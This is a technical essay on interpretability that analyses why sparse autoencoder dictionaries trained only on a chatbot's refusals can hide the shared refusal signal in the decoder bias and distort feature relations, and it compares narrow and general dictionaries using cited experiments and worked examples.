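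The new encoder offsets cancel the effect of $\mathbf{m}$, so every latent has the same strength as before, and the decoder bias adds $\mathbf{m}$ back. The reconstruction error $R$ and the penalty $P$ are therefore unchanged on every example. The same adjustment works in reverse, so the best latents for $\mathbf{x}$ are also the best latents for $\mathbf{z}$, whatever $\mathbf{m}$ is. Among refusals, $\mathbf{m}$ includes the shared refusal component, so the latents would be the same whether that component were 10 or 10,000.

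*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) contains an early version of this result: an autoencoder that can recover a sparse code from data without an offset can also recover it from data with one. Dorrell (2026) derives the result for the SAE loss in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. After he solves for the best bias, his formula for the dictionary contains only mean-subtracted activations.

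If a dictionary is trained only on refusals, a latent that is active in every refusal makes its loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose latent $i$ never falls below some strength $a_i > 0$ on the training data. Lowering its encoder offset by $a_i$ and adding $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the decoder bias leaves the reconstruction unchanged and reduces the penalty by $a_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ on every example. An optimal dictionary therefore has no latent that is active in every refusal, although an auditor looking for the cause of refusals might well start by looking for one.

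Top-k SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but a constant latent would use up one of the $k$ places on every example, so they also do better with the constant in the bias. Removing the biases does not guarantee a refusal latent either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when data vary only along one shared direction, infinitely many top-k SAEs without biases can reconstruct them perfectly. Some of these SAEs use pairs of latents that are mostly perpendicular to the shared direction, with perpendicular parts that cancel when the decoder adds them. Someone reading the latents one at a time could miss the shared direction.

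*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean activation before training, which deliberately removes the constant offset. This makes sense for describing variation around the average, but the offset may be the most important part for the instructor's question.

### A refusal axis and a topic axis

How useful a latent is to the SAE depends on how "nearly constant" the refusal component is. For example, the model's activation space might have two perpendicular axes, one for refusal and one for topic. Activations along the refusal axis average 10 before refusals and 0 before answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Activations along the topic axis are 4 if the prompt mentions drugs, which 30% of prompts in each group do, and 0 otherwise.

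The variance along the topic axis is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 4^2 = 3.36$ in either group. The variance along the refusal axis is only $0.5^2 = 0.25$ among refusals, but mixing in an equal number of answers adds $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 10^2 = 25$.

| Training data | Variance on refusal axis | Variance on topic axis | Refusal axis as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0.25 | 3.36 | 7% |
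| Half refusals, half answers | 25.25 | 3.36 | 88% |

The sparsity penalty widens this gap. If an activation lies a distance $t$ from the bias along a latent's unit-length direction, the best strength for that latent is $t - \lambda/2$, which lowers the loss by $(t-\lambda/2)^2$. The latent stays off when $t$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the cutoff is 0.5, so most of the variation in refusal strength is too small to activate any latent.

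Among refusals alone, a latent for unusually strong refusals would lower the average loss by about 0.02 if refusal strengths follow a bell curve. The topic latent would lower it by about 2.3. In the even mix of refusals and answers, a refusal latent would lower it by about 20. Adding answers therefore changes the refusal latent's effect on the loss from about a hundredth of the topic latent's effect to about nine times that effect, although the model itself has not changed.

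### Independent causes that look opposed

Looking only at refusals also changes how features relate to each other. Suppose 20% of prompts contain harmful content and, independently, 20% concern a subject that the operator (the business running the chatbot) has banned. The model refuses if either condition holds. Out of 100 prompts, 4 meet both conditions, 16 contain only harmful content, 16 concern only a banned subject and 64 meet neither condition, so the model refuses 36.

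Of the 20 refusals with a ban, 4 (20%) also have harmful content. All 16 refusals without a ban have harmful content, because otherwise the model would have answered. The two causes are uncorrelated across all prompts, but their correlation among refusals is −0.8. This is an example of Berkson's paradox, in which independent causes of an outcome can become correlated among the cases where the outcome occurred.

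The distortion can affect the latents themselves. Dorrell shows that two features that are never off at the same time cannot be stable as separate latents with similar directions. Among refusals, harm and ban are such a pair. His results for very wide dictionaries indicate that, when the penalty is small, an SAE would instead learn latents that point outward from the bias to the data. The best bias in that case is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

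Suppose harm and ban each add one unit to the activation, in perpendicular directions. In the full sample, most prompts have neither cause, so the bias is at the activation for those prompts, and the latents for harm and ban are correctly perpendicular. Among refusals, the geometric median is close to the midpoint between the harm-only and ban-only cases. One latent points toward "harm but no ban" and another toward "ban but no harm", with a cosine of −0.97 between them, and a third points toward prompts with both. An auditor would see something like a single scale from harm to ban, even though the model has two unrelated features.

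The size of this effect depends on how the causes combine. If harmful content multiplied a small chance of refusal by $a$ and a ban multiplied it by $b$, the two would remain independent among refusals, because

$$P(H,B \mid \text{refusal}) \propto P(H)\,a^{H} \times P(B)\,b^{B},$$

where $H$ and $B$ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. Refusals alone can't reveal which rule the model follows. An auditor who finds two opposed latents has to look at other prompts to learn whether the opposition is real.

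### Selecting on the outcome

Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from research on fast-growing economies. Scholars typically studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had kept organized labor under tight control, and many scholars concluded that labor repression contributes to growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on repression and found that slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often. Repression explained 7% of the variation in growth, with a slightly negative slope.

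Geddes identifies two errors that people can make with such samples. One is to treat whatever the selected cases have in common as a cause. For example, a safety concern preceded most of the refusals by the medical model with "verbalized thoughts", but it also preceded some of that model's answers to harmful requests. The other error is to assume that relationships among the selected cases hold for all cases, as an auditor would by concluding that harm and ban are opposites.

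Choosing cases by something correlated with the outcome has much the same effect as choosing them by the outcome itself. Among East Asian countries, repression explained 56% of the variation in growth, but those countries had grown unusually fast, so choosing them was close to choosing for fast growth. Prompts from a collection of harmful requests are a similar sample. The model may answer some of them, but those answers are mostly to requests it often refuses.

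Selection bias matters even to an auditor who cares only about refusals, because asking why the model refused instead of answering is also a question about answers. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) discusses why selection bias should concern researchers even if they don't want to generalize beyond their cases.

Epidemiologists have worked out what cases alone can show. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, while a case-only study compares groups of patients with each other. Rundle, Bader and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research*, describe a study of smoking and two subtypes of bladder cancer, tumors with and without a mutation in the gene p53. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the odds ratios for smoking when each subtype is compared with healthy controls, the patients alone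 give

$$\theta_{\text{case-only}} = \frac{\theta_1}{\theta_2}.$$

A value of 2 could mean that smoking doubles the odds of the first subtype and has no effect on the second, or that it has no effect on the first and halves the odds of the second. Similarly, if a latent for children is twice as strongly associated with "legal" refusals as with "safety" refusals, mentioning a child might make legal refusals more likely or safety refusals less likely.

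Another case-only design uses Berkson's paradox to measure how two factors interact. According to *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies*, if the factors are independent in the population and the disease is rare, their odds ratio among patients is approximately $e^{\beta_3}$, where $\beta_3$ measures how far their joint effect departs from the product of their separate effects. An auditor could use this design to test whether harmful content and an operator's ban reinforce each other. But the auditor would need outside knowledge to establish independence, and Rundle and colleagues argue that independence seldom holds in injury research, where factors such as drinking vary with age. It may not hold for chatbots either, since operators are likely to ban subjects that attract harmful requests.

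Sometimes a pattern is obvious without collecting comparison data. Rundle and colleagues mention that chimney sweeps were so common among scrotal cancer patients that the difference from the general population was plain. Similarly, nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals in *HealMed* were in two of the nine languages.

### Refused rather than what?

Philosophers of explanation make a more general version of this point. A "why" question usually has an implied alternative, and changing the alternative can change the correct answer. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton calls the alternative a foil. His example is paresis, a disease that some people with untreated syphilis get. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones did not have syphilis. On this account, explaining a contrast means finding a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other.

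The explanation for the paracetamol refusal depends on the foil, the case it is compared with. If the foil is an answered question about vitamin C, the difference may be the word "overdose". If it is the same question from someone who said she was a nurse, the difference may be the missing professional context. If it is a refused request for legal advice, the difference is the medical subject. A dictionary trained only on refusals supplies only other refusals as foils, but the instructor didn't ask how this refusal differs from those.

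A longer list of latents doesn't solve this. Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. A complete causal account of the smoke would include many causes of the car running normally, so removing one might just stop the engine. Similarly, the refusal depends on latents for English, questions and medicine, all of which the model would also need in order to answer.

Lipton observes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, such as Smith with paresis and Smith as he would have been without it. Jones is only a substitute for that comparison. Researchers can get closer to the ideal with language models because they can run the same prompt again with one component changed.

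The activation that precedes a response can't explain everything about it. When the same prompt leads to a refusal in some runs and an answer in others, the difference comes only from random token sampling. The activation can explain why the probability of refusal was 60% rather than, say, 2%.

### Where the argument gives way

The constant-component argument assumes that refusal strength varies little among refusals, but in practice it is graded. For example, the chatbot may refuse one question every time and another six times out of ten. If values on the refusal axis follow a bell curve over all prompts and the model refuses the top 16%, selecting only the refused prompts removes 80% of the variance on that axis. The remaining 20% might still be enough for a latent to capture. In the worked example, the refusal axis would have as much variance as the topic axis if its standard deviation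 among refusals were 1.8 instead of 0.5.

Such a latent would separate firm refusals from hesitant ones. It may well separate refusals from answers too, but that extrapolates beyond the training data. A model may also have more than one refusal direction. If refusals about self-harm and refusals about copyright leave different traces, each trace varies within the training set and can have its own latent, because the bias hides only what all the refusals share.

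The shared component remains in the decoder bias, and an auditor can compare the bias with the mean activation before answers. In the example, this recovers the difference of 10 on the refusal axis. But it can give wrong results on other axes, because the bias generally differs from the mean activation before refusals. With $\lambda = 1$, the bias on the topic axis settles at about 0.2, while the refusals average 1.2, and the topic latent makes up most of the difference. If only 10% of answered prompts mentioned drugs, the answers would average 0.4 on this axis. Comparing that average with the bias would suggest that answers involve drugs more than refusals do, when the opposite is true. Using the mean of the refusals instead of the bias avoids this error and gives the difference-in-means direction.

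The contrast doesn't have to be a second full set of activations. *Methods for modeling gene-environment interplay using polygenic risk scores* describes a case-only method that recovers the effect of a genetic score from patients, provided that outside data supply the score's mean and variance in the population. In terms of refusals, suppose a component $c$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all prompts. Refusals are rare, and each unit of $c$ multiplies the chance of one by $e^{\beta}$. Among refusals, the mean of $c$ shifts to $\mu + \sigma^2\beta$, so

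$$\beta = \frac{\bar c_{\text{refusals}} - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

If a component has mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, and its average on refusals is 1.5, then $\beta = 2$, and each one-unit increase in the component is associated with a 7.4-fold increase in the chance of refusal. This is still an association, but calculating it requires only two extra numbers per component.

Running the finished dictionary on answered questions can mislead. The refusal axis is always close to 10 in training, so the encoder offset can cancel almost any weight $w$ that a latent's encoder gives it, and training does little to constrain $w$. On an answered question, the axis drops to 0 and the latent's input falls by $10w$, so a weight of 0.1 would be enough to silence a latent whose usual strength is 1. A latent for drug dosages could then appear specific to refusals even though dosages are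 just as present in the answered question. One way to check is to add the missing refusal component to the answered activation before encoding it.

Latents can behave differently on unfamiliar data. Dorrell took an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations on web text and applied it to other material. A latent that had responded to islands and beaches became active on nested indentation in Python code.

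Causal tests are the best answer to the argument, because they create the missing contrast. In the example with harm and ban, removing the harm component from a harm-only refusal would make the model answer, but removing it from a refusal with both causes would not. The test needs no answered prompts. However, an auditor who tests the latents one by one will miss the shared component, because it is in the bias. The result also depends on the replacement value. If harm counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its average is 0.56 among refusals and 0.2 among all prompts. "Fixing it at its average" over refusals would therefore leave more than half of it in place.

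### Questions for refusals alone

A dictionary without a contrast set can still show what kinds of refusal there are and roughly how common each is, and it can help explain why a refusal is one kind rather than another. Geddes thinks studies of selected cases are ideal for working out in detail how something comes about, suggesting causes and finding anomalies. One anomaly worth investigating would be a paracetamol refusal whose active latents usually accompany copyright refusals.

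The share of refusals made for a given reason is easy to misread as the rate at which the model refuses for that reason. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 10,000 prompts, 10 of them on legal grounds. After an update, it refuses 25 of 10,000, again with 10 on legal grounds. The legal share has risen from 10% to 40%, but the model is no more likely to refuse for legal reasons than before.

### Adding answered questions

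The obvious fix is to pair refused prompts with similar ones the model answered and train on both. Fairly few answers can make the refusal component visible. In the example, if a share $\pi$ of the training data comes from answers, the variance along the refusal axis is $0.25 + 100\pi(1-\pi)$.

| Share of answers | Variance on refusal axis |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1.24 |
| 5% | 5.00 |
| 50% | 25.25 |

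When 5% of the examples are answers, the refusal axis already varies more than the topic axis. But Dorrell finds that when the penalty is small and more than half the data sit at one extreme of a single axis, that axis needs only one latent and the bias sits at that extreme. With 95% refusals, the bias would sit at "refusal", so the latent may be active on answers instead. To get a latent that turns on before refusals, most of the examples should be answers.

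An even mix of refusals and answers also removes most of the distortion between harm and ban, weakening their correlation from −0.8 to about −0.1. Restoring answers to their natural share of 64% removes the rest of the distortion.

A dictionary trained on answers as well as refusals is no longer behavior-conditioned. Some of its latents will describe differences among answers, which leaves fewer for kinds of refusal if the number of latents is fixed. The instructor may also learn little from the new refusal latent, since they already know that the model refused. So close to the response, a component that separates refusals from answers may simply be the model's preparation to write "I'm sorry".

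Matching hides the effect of whatever the two prompts in a pair have in common. If every refused overdose question has an answered partner that also mentions an overdose, the word "overdose" can't explain the difference within any pair, even if it makes refusals more likely in general. Lipton sees an advantage in holding similarities fixed, since this covers even those that nobody has noticed, but it helps only if the cause in question isn't one of them.

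Researchers also need to test every step of a proposed explanation against the answered prompts. Geddes criticizes Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which runs from a foreign military threat through a divided elite to a peasant revolt, because Skocpol used countries without revolutions to test the later steps but not the first. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions the theory requires. She found seven serious military defeats that were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, and only one that fit the theory.

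Suppose an auditor thinks that the word "overdose" makes the chatbot infer a risk of self-harm, and that this inference makes it refuse. To test this explanation, the auditor needs questions that contain "overdose" but don't prompt the inference, and questions where the chatbot infers a risk but still answers.

If a model always refuses a certain kind of request, there may be no closely matching prompt that it answers, and the nearest answered prompt will differ in many ways. The nursing instructor can more easily find a close match, because the chatbot answers almost every medical question.

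## Narrow and general dictionaries compared

A dictionary trained only on refusals hides most of what they have in common, but it would still be worth building if it showed details that a general dictionary misses. It might, because an SAE lowers its average loss most by giving latents to frequent concepts, so a rare concept gets its own latent only in a very large dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues measured this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They checked which concepts had a latent of their own and how often each name appeared in a sample of the training text. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent at a frequency slightly below

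$$\frac{1}{F_{\text{alive}}},$$

where $F_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that ever become active. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million. It had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

The same rule gives a rough idea of what the nursing instructor would need. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is a medical question, the average conversation has 500 tokens, and the model refuses 0.44% of medical questions, as GPT-4o did in *HealMed*. The decision point before such a refusal would then occur about once in 11 million tokens of chat, and a general dictionary would need about 11 million working latents to have an even chance of representing it separately. If a dictionary were trained only on these refusals, the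 decision point would be in every example and so end up in the decoder bias. The best training data probably lie between these extremes.

The rule may not apply as well to behaviors. Templeton and colleagues tested concepts that a single word can express, and they trained their SAEs on text similar to the model's training data. They could not tell whether a concept has to be frequent in the SAE's data or in the model's. If frequency in the model's data is what matters, narrowing the SAE's data would help less. An SAE can also represent a concept without a dedicated latent. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City, and latents for medicine and danger might together specify an overdose question.

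### Chats instead of web text

In 2024, researchers tested whether the choice of SAE training text matters for refusals. They trained two SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model by current standards. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used web text wrapped in the model's chat template, and the other used conversations between people and various chatbots.

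| Training text | Test text | $L_0$ | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chats | 75 | 75.4% |
| Chats | Web text | 71 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary did about six points better on its own kind of text than the other one did, and used fewer latents.

The gap was much wider for refusals. The researchers had a refusal direction for the model, which was a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts. They reconstructed the activations for both kinds of prompt with each SAE and subtracted the averages. The decoder bias cancels, which leaves

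$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F}\big(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on each kind of prompt. The chat dictionary's $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ was closer to the true direction. The researchers then kept only the latents with the largest differences and fitted new weights to them. It took more than 32 web-text latents to get closer to the refusal direction than a single chat latent did.

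The chat latents were also easier to interpret. Of the three with the largest differences, two were active on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third at the end of harmless requests. The top web-text latents included one often active at the end of the assistant's answers and one active on newlines, often in texts about chemistry. To test for an effect on behavior, the researchers took the latent in each dictionary closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from every layer and position while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat latent's direction prevented more refusals than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

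An SAE dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. (The base model is the version before chat training.) So the text mattered more than which model the activations came from. Even 100 million tokens of user instructions, without any answers, made a better dictionary than the web text.

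The researchers called this an interim report and trained only one SAE in each condition. A new random start can change most of a large dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that ReLU SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty, the kind used in the refusal experiment, were more stable than top-k SAEs. Still, a second run might have produced a different best latent and a ratio well above or below 32 to 1.

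The experiment supports training on chats, but refusals are a much narrower dataset. Chats include granted requests, and the chat dictionary had separate latents for the ends of harmful and harmless requests. A dictionary trained only on refusals would be unlikely to learn either latent.

A reader of the report asked whether a dataset can be too narrow, and what would happen if it contained only examples of refusal. The reply, offered as a guess, was that there would be few concepts to learn, so an SAE of the same width might use its spare capacity for niche combinations of them. This would lower the sparsity penalty and split features to an inconvenient degree. The reader suggested using a smaller dictionary.

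The closest thing to an experimental answer is a 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested how well a few SAE latents from a 9-billion-parameter chat model could identify harmful requests, including requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Fine-tuning general SAEs on chats closed about half the gap between the latents and a linear classifier trained directly on the activations, and training SAEs from scratch on chats did about equally well. They also added the classifier's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, in varying numbers of copies, and saw no significant difference.

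This suggests that most of the benefit comes from moving to chats, and that concentrating on the behavior adds little more. But it is weak evidence about a dictionary for refusals alone. The added prompts were only part of the mix, they included harmless requests, and Smith and colleagues labeled them by the user's intent, regardless of whether the model refused.

### Narrowing by subject

An examiner could instead restrict the dictionary to medicine. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs on about 195,000 clinical question-answer pairs, roughly 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope, a public set of general SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity.

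To see what each dictionary had missed, they also fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably left out directions that it could have represented. The medical SAEs left a smaller error than the general SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable.

The medical and general latents differed more in subject than in clarity. O'Neill and colleagues scored descriptions with F1, which combines the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent with the share of activating texts that fit the description. Among the examples they print, a medical latent for taste sensations scored 0.94 and one for infectious mononucleosis scored 1.00. The general examples include a latent for forms of "get" at 0.99 and one for the word "often" at 0.98, which doesn't help the instructor despite its high score.

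The comparison favors the medical SAEs because it uses medical text. In the refusal experiment, the chat dictionary lost its advantage when the researchers tested it on web text. The medical SAEs were also trained on 49 million of the 50 million tokens, which leaves little text for an independent test. The paper's discussion section says the medical SAEs' latents are better for steering, but its results sections report no steering experiment.

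A medical dictionary could still help with the paracetamol refusal. It might separate a question about a safe dose from one about an overdose, where a general dictionary has a single latent for drugs. But it was trained on exam questions with correct answers, which included no refusals or decision points. It could therefore give a more detailed description of the student's question and still not show why the chatbot declined.

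The textbook experiments described earlier compared fine-tuning, training from scratch and training on a general SAE's errors. Fine-tuning and training from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better when reconstructions replaced the real activations. Training on the errors produced latents that were rarer in web text and less similar to the general SAE's.

Two people then rated 100 latents trained from scratch and 100 trained on the errors for how specific they were to mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which were which. The latents trained on errors scored higher on average, and the same happened for biology. Across both subjects, the raters marked 22 of the latents trained on errors as particularly nice, compared with 7 of those trained from scratch. Specificity is useful to someone who wants new mathematical concepts, but it is less clearly useful for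 explaining a refusal, since the cause could be a broad latent for danger that the general SAE already has.

Fine-tuning can also make a dictionary worse on general text, which the textbook experiments did not measure. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned a general SAE on United Nations debates as part of their boosting experiments. Explained variance rose from 0.69 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text. A second SAE trained on the general SAE's errors reached 0.77 on the debates and left general performance unchanged. If fine-tuning on refusals did similar damage, the dictionary would be a poor tool for reading the answered questions with which refusals must be compared.

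### Narrowing to one task

Medical text varies widely, whereas the activations before a single behavior may all come from similar prompts. The naming task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* is closer to that situation. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to supply the name that appears only once in the prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared SAEs trained on this task with SAEs trained on web text.

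They also had something that is usually missing, a good dictionary to compare against. Earlier research had shown that three attributes determine how the model handles each sentence: the correct name, the repeated name and which of them comes first. For each value $v$ of an attribute $a$, they computed a direction

$$\mathbf{u}_{a=v} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid a=v] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}],$$

and approximated an activation as the overall mean plus one such direction per attribute. To change the correct name from Mary to Anna, they subtracted the direction for Mary and added the one for Anna. They counted an edit as successful if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the activation from a real sentence about Anna. Leaving aside edits of the repeated name, which were hard to evaluate, this worked more than 80% of the time.

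Neither kind of SAE did as well. Editing the task SAEs could change the order of the names with two to six latents, but had only a small effect on the correct name. The web-text SAEs often needed edits to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, and these edits sometimes replaced nearly everything the SAE had captured. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and these were about as good for editing as the web-text SAEs.

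Yet the task and web-text SAEs had similar kinds of readable latents. Judging only by labels, the instructor could rate two refusal dictionaries equally good even though one gave much less control over the model.

This is the best evidence for narrowing to a single behavior, although the researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively and the result depends on how they designed the sentences. They varied the names and their order independently, so the training data contained all the contrasts that mattered for the answer. A set of refusals has no such design, because nobody knows in advance which attributes matter, and the most important one, whether the model refuses, is the same in every example.

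### Splitting, occlusion and absorption

A latent can be active for a sensible reason and still give a misleading picture of the model. Feature splitting is the mildest case. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Each of the eleven was more specific, so the split added detail.

The task SAEs split a feature less usefully. Which name comes first has only two possible values, but the SAEs often spread it over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences that had the same name order and nothing else obvious in common. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. SAEs trained from other random starts or on other sentences found similar latents more often than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just noise.

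Feature splitting also appeared in an experiment on artificial data with two round clusters. One latent per cluster would be the natural description, but an SAE with enough randomly placed latents reached a lower loss. This was true for any weight on the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. The result gives some support to the guess that a refusals-only dictionary would split its features, and collecting more refusals would not necessarily prevent the splitting. An auditor would then see a single cause as ten minor ones, and ablating any one of them might change very little.

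Occlusion means that a stronger feature crowds out a weaker one that matters just as much. One attention head in GPT-2 Small represents both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. The directions for the correct name are slightly longer, and across a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned latents for many correct names but very few repeated ones. When the researchers shrank the correct-name directions in the activations, latents for repeated names began to appear, and shrinking them further produced more of these latents.

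The loss is squared error, so a feature that is 20% longer adds 44% more error if the SAE ignores it. The loss doesn't measure the feature's effect on the answer. A refusal dictionary could therefore have detailed latents for the topics of refused questions but none for a weakly represented cue that changed the decision. Narrowing the training data doesn't fix this, since the occlusion occurred in SAEs trained on a single task.

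In absorption, a latent stays off in some cases where its concept is present, because a more specific latent activates instead. Shi and colleagues review a two-feature case that shows why. Let $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent medicine and overdoses, and suppose overdoses come up only in medical text. Every activation is then $0$, $\mathbf{w}_1$ or $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$. With one latent for each feature, an overdose question activates both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

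The overdose latent could instead point along $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$ and reconstruct the activation alone. Its strength would be $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty about 1.41. The medicine latent has to stay off in this case, and encoder weights of $\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2$ achieve that:

$$(\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2)\cdot\mathbf{w}_1 = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2) = 0.$$

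Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, so training favors the second one. An auditor looking at the paracetamol question would then find the medicine latent inactive and might conclude that the model had not recognized the question as medical.

This error cannot occur in a general dictionary that is too small to have an overdose latent. Training on medical questions adds that latent, but may also stop the medicine latent from firing on text about overdoses. In a broad comparison cited by Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

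### Labels that depend on the data

Even a latent without these faults needs a label, and the label depends on which texts the labeler sees. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. Within one dataset, the sentences often seemed to share a simple concept, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to represent a different one. They attributed this illusion partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

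A dictionary for one subject or behavior uses an even narrower slice of the data. One of the medical latents that O'Neill and colleagues list is labeled "lapse feature", and its examples are prolapses of a heart valve and of the uterus. These examples fit a latent for the medical condition just as well as one for the letters "lapse". Text about time-lapse photography could help decide between the two, but clinical questions are unlikely to mention it.

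In the textbook experiments, the researchers described each latent twice, once from textbooks and once from web text. This precaution is sensible but doesn't always work. One latent responded to associativity in the mathematics books but never became active in the web text, so there was nothing to compare. Automated scores can miss the problem too, because "the medical condition" and "the letters" will both score well if the judge tests each label only on more text from the same source.

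For refusals, the narrowest slice contains only activations at the single template token before the answer. These activations vary with the prompt, but the token is always the same, so highlighting it doesn't show a labeler which words mattered. The labeler has to infer a concept from whole prompts, all of which were refused.

### Wider dictionaries or more data

A general dictionary might match a narrow one if it were wide enough. The write-up of the refusal experiment proposed testing existing general dictionaries with up to a million latents, but nobody seems to have published that comparison for the refusal direction. The effect of widening on reconstruction is better known. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, November 2026) reported on 96 SAEs trained on web-text activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents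 raised the best explained variance from 65.3% to 72.0%.

That is roughly what switching from web text to chats achieved in the refusal experiment, though with different models and test texts. The gain from widening required eight times as many latents and is an average over web text, so little of it may concern refusals. The medical comparison also provides no evidence that width alone is enough. O'Neill and colleagues trained medical dictionaries with up to about a million latents, and these consistently outperformed the corresponding general ones.

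A wider dictionary also needs more data. Koriagin and colleagues fixed the length of training and varied the number of different activations, repeating them as needed. With 32,000 latents and 128 million training activations in total, a dictionary trained on one million different activations, each repeated 128 times, explained 58.7% of the variance, compared with 66.1% when every activation was new. Quality leveled off at about 20 million different activations for 16,000 latents and 160 million for 128,000, or roughly 1,200 per latent in both cases.

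Narrower text did not reduce the number of activations needed. A dictionary of 32,000 latents needed 40 million activations for Python code, the same as for web text, and 80 million for mathematical text. If refusals also required 1,200 activations per latent, 50,000 refusals would support a dictionary of only about 40 latents. This estimate extrapolates far, from dictionaries hundreds of times larger. Activations at a single template token vary in fewer dimensions than activations from ordinary text, so they may need fewer examples. But these figures are for reconstruction, which is easier to achieve than reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the training data from 5 to 500 million tokens for four kinds of SAE. Reconstruction often came close to its best level with much less than the full amount, while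 the reproducibility of the features kept improving.

Repeating the refusals cannot supply what the collection lacks. If a kind of refusal has probability $p$, a collection of $U$ independent refusals contains no example of it with probability

$$(1-p)^U.$$

If only one refusal in 50,000 is of a particular kind, a collection of 50,000 refusals has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. Training repeatedly on the same examples can also make an SAE worse on other kinds of text. In its physics experiments, *Decoding Dark Matter* found that extra passes over a small seed set improved results on similar physics papers but worsened them on physics questions written as instructions. It suggests that the SAE may have learned the format of the papers. A collection of refusals from one source could have the same problem, and a test set from that source would not reveal it.

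A small dictionary avoids some of the splitting but can blend correlated features. In the toy models of *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE with one latent blended two correlated features, while an SAE with two latents recovered both perfectly. Refused prompts surely involve more than 40 features. If drug dosages and self-harm often occur together in them, a 40-latent dictionary might combine the two in a single latent, and the instructor couldn't tell from it which one the model reacted to.

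Separating them takes more latents, and therefore more data than the refusals provide. Answered questions are the obvious source, since GPT-4o answered more than 200 medical questions in *HealMed* for every one it refused.

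## Picking behavior-related features from a general dictionary

An auditor with too few refusals to train a behavior-conditioned dictionary may still have enough to find refusal-related latents in a general one. This is the closest alternative method, and it leaves the general dictionary unchanged, using the refusals only to choose which latents to read. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated refusal directions from only 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. Directions from separate samples of the same kind were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities above 0.95. Ranking thousands of individual latents probably takes more prompts than that, but far fewer than 50,000.

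### Rules for choosing latents

The simplest rule counts how often each latent is active. For a set $S$ of decision-point activations, the firing rate of latent $i$ is

$$p_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[f_i(\mathbf{x})>0\big],$$

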